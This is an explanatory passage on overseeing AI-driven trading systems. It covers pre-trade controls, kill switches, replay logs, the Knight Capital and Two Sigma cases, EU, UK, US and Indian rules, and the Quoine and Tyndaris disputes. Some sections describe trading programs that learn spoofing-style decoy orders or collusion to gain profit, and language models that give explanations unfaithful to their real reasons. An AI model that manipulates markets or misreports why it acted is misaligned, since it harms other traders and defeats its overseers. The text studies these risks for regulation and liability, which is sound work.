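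Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023), an article about Gensler's views, suggests a "sniff test", in which an older and more explainable linear model checks the complex model's results. The three-feature model shows how this might work. Suppose there are three times as many shares on offer as bid for (I = −0.5), with T = 0.2 and V = 0.8. The original model gives a probability of 0.542 and the system buys. The simpler formula fitted to calm months gives 0.464. The check would flag this order for a person to review, which is useful, but it can't show which model is right. A firm that blocked every flagged order would lose whatever benefit the complex model brings, because the two models make different decisions only on those orders.

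### What tests and limits can show

The AFM suggests that firms may need extensive scenario tests to map how an algorithm trades in any relevant circumstances. Firms can only test a sample of these circumstances, because even ten features with five levels each allow nearly 10 million combinations. If a system behaves properly in 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios, an engineer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in 1,000 of all possible scenarios. At that rate, a system that sends 100,000 orders a day could still send about 100 bad ones. The AFM adds that the simulated market has to be realistic enough to include the reactions of other algorithms, which the firm cannot inspect.

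Stress tests deliberately expose a trading system to extreme conditions. The OECD recommends testing with artificial data that includes crises, and says that some supervisors, such as Germany's, sometimes set the scenarios themselves. A stress test can show that a system keeps buying throughout a 30% fall, but a system that passes has been shown to cope only with the crises included in the test.

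Firms also have to decide when to repeat the tests. The AFM asks at what point an updated algorithm becomes a new one. Suppose the small model's interaction weight moves from −0.9 to −1.5 in sixty weekly steps instead of over one weekend. Each step would change the probability in the earlier example by about 0.00025, too little for anyone to notice, but together the steps would still prevent the purchase. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, addressed this in a February 2026 briefing. As the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, firms should assess the cumulative effect of small changes, because together they may require new tests.

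Once the system is trading, pre-trade controls check each order before it leaves the firm. ESMA expects both hard blocks, which automatically stop an order that exceeds a limit, and soft blocks, which only alert the trader. It also expects firms to account for the full range of signals the system could produce when they set the limits, and to consider whether the model can produce different outputs from the same inputs. The purchase of 500 shares for €10,007 would pass any sensible limit even if the feed had frozen, because the limits check the order's size and price, not the data that led to it.

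A faulty system can also send many small orders that each look normal. To catch this, ESMA expects the trader in charge and a separate risk function to monitor trading in real time, with the power to stop an algorithm in one instrument or altogether. Odd behaviour is harder for them to recognise when the firm can't predict what its model will do, because they have less to compare the behaviour with.

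A kill switch shuts the whole system down. The OECD notes that Canada requires firms to have one and that firms need to test their switches. The advantage of a kill switch is that a firm can use it without first understanding the fault. But it leaves the firm with the positions the system has already taken, and someone has to decide to use it unless the firm has linked it to an automatic limit.

### Knight Capital: readable code and 45 minutes of confusion

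On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of a program that used no machine learning. The program, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders and sent the pieces to the market, so it was an execution algorithm in the sense used here. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

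The fault dated back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded, and did not retest Power Peg afterward. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, they started the old function, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending more orders.

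The router produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10%.

Anyone with the code and enough time could explain what happened, as the SEC later did in a few paragraphs, but Knight's staff did not have enough time. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, presumably because it was the latest change. This activated the old function on those servers too,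 and the losses grew.

A simple control could have stopped the trading without anyone having to explain it. Knight had nothing that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block orders. The main monitoring screen did not show the limits and gave no automatic alerts. Knight had no procedure for shutting down the router when it malfunctioned.

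The case partly supports the firms in the AFM's inquiry, because a check on output would have worked better than any amount of readability. But it also shows that, during an incident, people who try to repair a system without the right explanation can make it worse. Knight had also treated an earlier fault narrowly. In October 2011, one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

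### Two Sigma: altered models and a slow repair

Knight's fault was obvious within minutes, but a changed model can trade for years without triggering an alarm. In 2025, the SEC announced a settlement with Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades on computer models' forecasts. By March 2019, employees had recognized weaknesses in some of the models that could hurt clients' returns, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee it had failed to supervise made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The settlement also covered a breach of whistleblower protection rules.

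The SEC brought a separate case against a developer of these models. FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* reports that the SEC alleges he secretly manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his pay, while claiming that they produced unique forecasts. Uniqueness matters because a firm that treats two nearly identical forecasts as independent counts the same evidence twice and may buy twice as much as it should.

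Most of the controls described above would probably miss an altered model, because it can send orders of normal size at normal prices. Its profits may fall, but returns are so noisy that a small decline can take years to detect. A replay that used the altered model would reproduce the orders exactly, so it wouldn't reveal the change either. To detect the change, the firm has to compare the model in use with the version it approved. Software can do this with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if any number in the file changes.

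Two Sigma's employees knew about the weaknesses for more than four years, but this did not protect clients. If a client had asked why the firm had relied on one of those forecasts, admitting that employees knew about the weaknesses would have been embarrassing.

### What a log has to contain

To replay the purchase at 10:31:07, engineers need four things from the log: the inputs, the model version, the random seed and the output.

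The inputs are the feature values the model received. A careful firm also keeps the order book messages used to compute them, so that engineers can compare a frozen feed with the exchange's own records. The model version includes the weights, the buying threshold and the rules for sizing and netting. The seed is necessary if the program makes random choices, as a reinforcement-learning program does when it tries an action. The output should include the forecast of 0.541 and the other model's order to sell 300 shares as well as the final order for 500, because otherwise engineers can't tell where a failed replay went wrong. For a language-model agent, the log must also include the full prompt, the text the model wrote and the results of any tools it used, though even then a rerun may produce a different order.

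The features take up little space. With 1,000 features of four bytes each and one decision a second, a session of eight and a half hours needs about 122 megabytes per share. Keeping all the data used to train the model is more expensive, and the OECD mentions the cost as a practical difficulty.

The OECD suggests that firms keep their data and code so that they can reproduce a model's results for a past date. But it warns that retraining on the same data may not produce the same model, so a firm should save the trained model itself. A near copy is not good enough. *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2023) compared deep-learning models that differed only slightly and found that they made similar predictions but had different explanations. An engineer who replayed a purchase on last week's version of the model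 might therefore get the same order but report the wrong reason for it.

A successful replay shows that the model produces the recorded order when given the recorded inputs. This verifies the record but doesn't explain the order, since a program with a misplaced minus sign would place the same bad order every time. But engineers also need a replay to find out what would have changed the decision, so a firm without a log can neither verify the order nor explain it.

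### Do human traders do any better?

Operators can object that nobody demands this much explanation from people. The OECD reports a concern that AI may face stricter demands for explanation than other complex mathematical models. Human traders also give reasons that may be false, and psychologists have known for decades how easily this happens.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. The planted-hint tests on language models gave much the same result. A trader who says that a share "looked cheap" may sincerely believe it and still be wrong about what prompted the purchase.

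A trader's intuition can be sound even if the trader can't explain it. Kahneman and Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that sound intuition requires an environment with regular patterns and enough practice with feedback to learn them. A fire commander's feeling that a building is about to collapse can meet these conditions. Kahneman and Klein were much less confident in a trader's feeling about a share, because if public information reliably showed how the share would do, its price would already reflect it.

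The same conditions are a reasonable test for a machine. A model that forecasts one second ahead gets thousands of results a day and may well pass. A person or program that picks shares for the next year gets little feedback. The comparison with people therefore supports holding people and machines to the same standard of evidence. It does not justify the machine's order, because a trader's purchase on an unfounded hunch is also unjustified.

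The comparison with human traders is weaker when it comes to the damage a mistake can do. A trader who misreads the market might place a dozen bad orders in a morning, while Knight's router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. A trader is also more likely to notice absurd data, such as an unadjusted share split. And a supervisor can ask a trader what he intended and check the answer against his messages to colleagues, which may be good evidence even if his account of his own thinking is not.

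In another respect, the machine is easier to investigate than a human trader. If the firm kept the machine's log, engineers can rerun the small model on the market data from 10:31:07 as often as they like, changing one input at a time. A trader can't make the decision again under the same conditions, because he would remember how the shares did afterwards.

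## What regulators and courts require when the reason is unknown

Trading rules in the European Union, Britain, the United States and India mostly require firms to control their systems. They do not require firms to keep a reason on file for every order, although during an investigation a supervisor can ask about a single order, such as the purchase of 500 shares at 10:31:07. A missing reason causes more trouble once somebody suspects manipulation or goes to court.

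### Control and understanding in EU law

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and keep their systems from contributing to a disorderly market. Supervisors can also ask a firm to describe its strategies, limits and tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed duties.

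Under Article 2 of RTS 6, compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's trading algorithms operate, and stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. The AFM suggests that for machine learning, this includes knowing the basics, such as what it means to use a neural network instead of a linear regression. A compliance officer could know all this and still be unable to explain why a model made a particular forecast.

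A recital, one of the introductory passages that explain a regulation's aims, sets a higher standard. It states that a firm's regular self-assessment should give it a "full understanding" of its algorithms, including those it bought. But recitals do not create duties of their own. If full understanding means being able to say why each weight has its particular value, even the creators of a large model could not achieve it.

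Article 5 requires firms to develop and test an algorithm to ensure it "does not behave in an unintended manner". This is easy to apply to the traders' handwritten rule. They intended to buy after a rise of more than 1%, so a purchase after a fall is unintended. The creators of a learned model may have intended only that it forecast well. When the weight of −0.9 stops the small model's system from buying in a volatile market with heavy bidding, nobody intended it either to buy or not to buy in those conditions.

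The AFM accepts that a firm may discover how such a model behaves only by running it. The firm can make the duty more workable by writing down beforehand which behaviour it would count as unintended, such as buying more than 5,000 shares in a minute or cancelling more than 95% of its orders. Engineers can then check the system's behaviour against this list without explaining it, but the list will contain only the kinds of misbehaviour somebody thought of.

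Article 9 also requires a yearly self-assessment. The firm's risk managers review its algorithms, strategies and governance and write a report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. The firm must fix any deficiencies. This makes it hard for managers to claim that they knew nothing about a system, but the reviewers cannot examine each order individually, because a system that sends 100,000 orders a day sends about 25 million a year.

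Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm responsible for each order, along with the trader, desk or client. Article 13 requires a surveillance system that can replay orders and transactions. The firm must therefore be able to show which algorithm bought the 500 shares and which messages it sent to the exchange. However, RTS 6 does not expressly require the firm to keep the feature values and trained weights that engineers need to rerun the decision.

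### ESMA asks for explainable algorithms

ESMA (2026) moved towards requiring explanations in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026. ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. It reasons that algorithms "should be explainable" because compliance staff must understand how they operate, and it says firms must make sure they can adequately explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

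ESMA does not define "explainable". Since its argument starts from a general understanding of how a system operates, it probably means a general explanation. For the small model, a firm might say that the system forecasts prices from the order book, buys when the probability of a rise exceeds 0.52, and gives less weight to imbalance when prices are volatile. That describes the system fairly well but does not explain any particular order. ESMA also sets no standard for choosing between conflicting explanations, such as Shapley values calculated from different baselines.

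ESMA says firms must run new tests after a material change, which it defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider retesting. Read literally, the definition could cover almost every retraining, and a firm that retrains its model nightly can hardly repeat all its tests each time.

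ESMA warns that small recalibrations may add up to an untested material change. As a practical compromise, the firm could compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, instead of with the previous one. In the earlier example, sixty weekly updates each lowered the probability by 0.00025, for a total of 0.015. An alarm set at a difference of 0.005 would never go off if the firm compared each version with the previous one, but it would go off after about 20 weeks if the firm compared each version with the tested one.

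An investment firm that buys its algorithm from a vendor keeps all of these duties. ESMA says the firm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules. Its contract with the vendor should give it access to data and test records, and it must be able to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. These terms help when the vendor is withholding information, but not when the vendor has no explanation either.

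The rules apply whenever a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size, even if a trader approves the order before it is sent. They do not apply if the program only alerts a trader to an opportunity and the trader places the order by hand. Two purchases of 500 shares could therefore be based on the same opaque forecast, yet the rules would cover only one of them.

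The briefing is not binding, and firms do not have to justify departing from it. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS still advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. This advice seems right, because a firm that cannot explain its algorithm at all may struggle to convince a supervisor that its staff meet the binding standard in Article 2.

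The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds little. According to ESMA, algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the Act, although the list of such uses is reviewed annually. Credit scoring is on the list, and the Act gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but nobody has a similar right concerning an order to buy shares. The Act's transparency rules may still apply to a trading firm's AI system if it deals directly with people, such as a chatbot that takes investors' instructions.

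### An international list of questions

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of the world's securities regulators, published its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) on 25 May 2026. The toolkit gives supervisors guidance on everything from traditional machine learning to AI agents, but IOSCO describes its tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive. It includes sample questions that supervisors can put to firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026).

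A bulletin published by Mondaq quotes IOSCO's warning that hard-to-interpret systems may limit people's ability "to diagnose the root causes of incidents". IOSCO also asks supervisors to consider how much control people have over a system. A person may use the system's recommendations freely, approve each action before it happens, have the chance to veto it, or play no part. No person played a part in the purchase at 10:31:07.

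Giving a trader one second to veto each order would move the system into a category with more oversight, but the trader could not assess a thousand features in that time. IOSCO warns that human overseers may rely too much on AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately, so supervisors should check whether those overseers have the knowledge to do the job.

XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the toolkit also calls for inventories of AI systems, logs of the outcomes they generate and explainability of their logic. A supervisor could not replay the purchase at 10:31:07 from logs of outcomes alone.

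Few supervisors could investigate such a purchase using only their own tools. IOSCO surveyed its members and found that only a few monitor trading in real time and most respondents do not use AI in their monitoring. Supervisors mostly learn about firms' AI through reports, inspections and conversations, so they depend heavily on the firms' records and on what the firms' staff can explain.

### Britain, the United States and India

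Britain kept the EU rules on algorithmic trading when it left the EU. The FCA's glossary entry *MiFID RTS 6* confirms that a UK version of the regulation is part of UK law. British firms therefore have similar duties to understand, test and control their algorithms, but ESMA's briefing does not apply to them. UK RTS 6 does not require them to explain each trade.

American rules for brokers also focus mainly on control. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed set limits or appear erroneous, and the chief executive must certify the controls each year. The Knight Capital case was the first the SEC brought under this rule. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to register as securities traders and pass an exam. They do not have to explain each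 of the algorithm's orders.

In 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed rules that would have let officials inspect trading firms' source code without a subpoena. It withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted principles that require exchanges to guard against disruption by electronic trading. Source code would have revealed a great deal about the traders' 1% rule but much less about a learned model.

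American investment advisers have a duty that comes closer to requiring justification. They must act in their clients' best interest, which the SEC said in 2019 includes investigating an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An adviser could probably meet this duty with good evidence about a model's forecasts, even without knowing why the model made a particular one. That would be harder if the adviser knew the model had a serious weakness, as employees at Two Sigma did.

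In a February 2025 circular on algorithmic trading by retail investors, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) created a separate legal category for "black box" algorithms, whose logic users cannot see or replicate. The provider of a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on it. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again and prepare a new report.

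SEBI's definition depends on what the user knows, so even the traders' 1% rule would be a black box if the provider kept it secret. The research report is closer to a justification of the whole strategy than to an explanation of one trade. A provider could use it to say why order book imbalance should predict prices, but a customer would not learn from it why the system bought at 10:31:07. It is unclear how SEBI's rule applies to a model that changes its weights every night while its code stays the same.

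### Manipulation that nobody intended

The reason for an order matters much more when a supervisor suspects manipulation. American law bans spoofing in futures markets and defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In 2013 guidance, the CFTC said that recklessness does not meet this intent requirement. Honest market makers also cancel many bids, so the trader's purpose separates lawful trading from a crime.

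When people write the program, their instructions can reveal that purpose. Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, used programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other, then quickly cancelled the large ones. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with less than 0.1% of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". A jury convicted him in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

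A program that learns by trial and error might trade the same way without anyone asking for a decoy. Suppose its only reward is profit, and during training it happens to bid for 2,000 shares, sell 500 to programs that react to the imbalance, and cancel the bid. If it earns €5 each time, its estimated value for those actions rises until it chooses them regularly. An investigator would find high values for bidding and cancelling in the program's table of estimates, but no human instruction except to make money.

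The AFM thinks a reinforcement-learning program would probably learn to manipulate markets if doing so were profitable and other programs were vulnerable. Some of the trading firms it interviewed shared this concern. The AFM cites a 2020 study in which Takanobu Mizuta trained a program in an artificial market. Manipulation emerged as the program's best strategy, although Mizuta had not intended it to manipulate prices. The study used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful strategies, rather than reinforcement learning. An artificial market may also be easier to manipulate than a real one.

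To test what the bids were for, engineers could retrain the program in a simulated market where other traders ignore large bids, much as Dou and colleagues retrained their programs without the last price. If the new version never learned to place the bids, that would be good evidence that they were profitable because they misled other traders. It would not prove that any person intended to mislead them.

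The operator's later conduct may provide that proof. Suppose the firm's surveillance flags the pattern, and the head of trading reads the report but leaves the program running because it makes money. Prosecutors then have evidence of what a person knew and chose. An operator who never looks leaves much less evidence, so firms have an incentive not to look if liability depends on intent alone.

EU law depends less on intent. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, placing an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulation makes a narrow exception for people who can show that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Supervisors can therefore act against the program in the example without proving that anyone meant to deceive, although the EU's criminal rules on manipulation do require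 intent.

A missing reason therefore helps the defendant in an American spoofing case, because the prosecution has to prove intent. In an EU administrative case, however, the firm may need a reason to persuade the supervisor that a cancelled bid for 2,000 shares reflected a genuine change in its forecast. It will struggle to do this without saved forecasts.

### Who should be liable

Yavar Bathaee argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that opaque systems undermine two common legal tests. Intent is hard to establish when no person chose the harmful act, and so is causation, because the law often limits liability to harm that somebody could have foreseen.

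Bathaee calls a black box weak if experts can at least roughly rank the importance of its inputs, and strong if they cannot. The regression with 1,000 features is a weak black box. However, a ranking of its inputs would not show whether anyone meant to deceive other traders, because a model can depend heavily on imbalance whether or not it is manipulative.

He proposes a sliding scale. Courts would keep the usual tests of intent and causation when people supervise a system or can understand it, and relax them when a system acts on its own or is opaque. A trader who approved each order from a readable model would be liable only under the usual tests. A firm that let an opaque program trade alone could be liable without proof that anyone intended manipulation, for example if it had tested the program carelessly.

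In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl similarly argue that black-box trading systems can defeat market abuse laws based on intent and causation, and they propose principles for reforming the law. They also worry about programs that learn to restrain competition. In a passage quoted by the AFM, they describe such coordination as arising "without any prior human intent". An agreement would be hard to prove in these cases because the firms may never have communicated.

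A simpler remedy would be strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm its system causes regardless of intent or care. A firm could no longer benefit from knowing little about its own system, and a court would not have to examine how the model works. The loss would also fall on the party that earns the profits and decides how much freedom to give the program.

Bathaee opposes strict liability because he thinks it would discourage innovation and keep smaller firms out. The second concern is plausible, since a large firm can absorb a rare €50 million claim that would bankrupt a small one. It would also be hard to define which conduct should create liability, because honest cancellations can move prices too. A rule that covered every misleading signal might lead market makers to place fewer bids and offers, which would make trading more expensive for everyone else.

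These objections are weaker if the firm only has to give up what it gained. If the learned decoy earned €200,000 before anyone noticed, making the firm repay that sum would remove the profit without treating anyone as a criminal, and it would not bankrupt a firm that still had the money. Repayment alone would be a weak deterrent, though, because a firm that expected to escape detection half the time would still profit on average. Adding a penalty for inadequate testing would give firms a reason to look for manipulation before they start trading.

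Mizuta similarly proposed that the law require builders to prevent their systems from manipulating markets. A builder could test for manipulation in a simulated market that contains programs vulnerable to spoofing. Passing the test would not prove that the system is harmless, for the same reasons that other scenario tests cannot.

### Quoine: the programmer's knowledge

In contract disputes, a court may also have to decide what a party knew when a program made the contract. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a market maker, traded on it using a program that B2C2's owner, Maxime Boonen, had written. According to Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, Boonen included "deep prices" in the program to protect B2C2 in uncertain market conditions.

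In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's software stopped it from receiving prices from other exchanges, and most offers disappeared from its order book. The platform then automatically closed some customers' positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency. The best price available was B2C2's deep price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

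Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of a unilateral mistake, which occurs when one party is wrong about a fundamental term and the other knows it. B2C2's program had no beliefs, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted, and the majority chose the programmer's. According to the law firm RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the majority reasoned that such algorithms operate within limits set by the programmer and generally do only what the programmer told them to do.

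The test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of this. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) reports that the majority found he lacked the necessary knowledge. The majority also considered the customers mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine was liable for reversing the trades.

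The decision concerned a deterministic program, which Clifford Chance defines as one that always gives the same output for the same input and cannot develop its own responses to changing conditions. A trained regression with fixed weights meets the first part of this definition, because engineers can replay it and get the same output. It is debatable whether it meets the second part, since nobody wrote its responses. A language-model agent that buys in one run and holds in the next, given the same input, does not meet the first part.

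Suppose a trained market-making program offers a €20 share at €5,000. In training, such offers cost nothing and occasionally brought a huge profit, so the program kept making them. Its creator chose the reward and the permitted actions but never thought about a price of €5,000, and so did not know that only a mistaken buyer would accept it. If a faulty system at another firm accepts the offer, the trade would stand under the majority's test unless a court decided that the creator should have known.

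The creator of a system nobody understands could therefore be in a stronger position than Boonen, who could be questioned about why he chose his prices. Part of the decision limits this advantage by extending the relevant period. The trial judge had considered only the time of writing, but according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the period runs from the programming until the program makes the contract. If the person running the learned program notices the €5,000 offer at noon and leaves it there to catch a mistaken buyer, a court could consider that when judging a trade at one o'clock.

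Lord Mance, the only dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. At 250 times the market price, such a trader would have recognised a serious mistake immediately. This test works equally well for a learned program because it does not require a state of mind behind the price. However, it gives traders less certainty, because judges could disagree about whether a price 30% from the market is an obvious mistake.

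The majority's approach lets firms rely on completed trades, which matters when one trade automatically triggers others. But the majority's reason for examining the programmer's knowledge is much weaker when the programmer did not set the prices. The trial judge had already said that the law might need to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. The decision does not bind courts outside Singapore.

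### Tyndaris: what the investor was told

*Who to Sue When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* (Beardsworth and Kumar, Bloomberg, 2019) describes an English dispute in which Samathur Li, a Hong Kong businessman, complained about a system that traded for him. Li had agreed to let the system, called K1, manage $2.5 billion, $250 million of it his own and the rest borrowed. The investment firm Tyndaris offered K1, which searched news and social media for signs of investor sentiment and then traded futures on American shares.

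K1 had earned double-digit returns in simulations, but it began to lose money in live trading, including more than $20 million on one day in February 2018. Tyndaris sued Li's company, VWM, for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM countersued for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied this.

The large loss came from a stop-loss order, which sells automatically when the price reaches a set level, so the sale was easy to explain. Li's lawyers argued that a system as sophisticated as the one Tyndaris had described would not have triggered the stop-loss order. To test that argument, a court might have needed to know how K1 chose its positions, and perhaps what a better system would have done.

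The case reportedly settled before trial, so it produced no ruling on whether Tyndaris had misled its client or on how much a seller must understand about an AI system. In English law, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 provides part of an answer. A party whose false statement of fact led the other to enter a contract is generally liable for the loss, unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

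A seller who makes confident claims about a system it cannot explain therefore takes a legal risk. It may be able to prove that a simulation earned the stated return if it kept the results. A claim that the system understands market sentiment is much harder to support, because good simulated returns could have come from luck or from information that was not available at the time. Records of the tests, and of what Tyndaris's staff knew about them when they described K1 to Li, could have helped a court decide the legal claim even if nobody could explain why K1 had made a particular trade.
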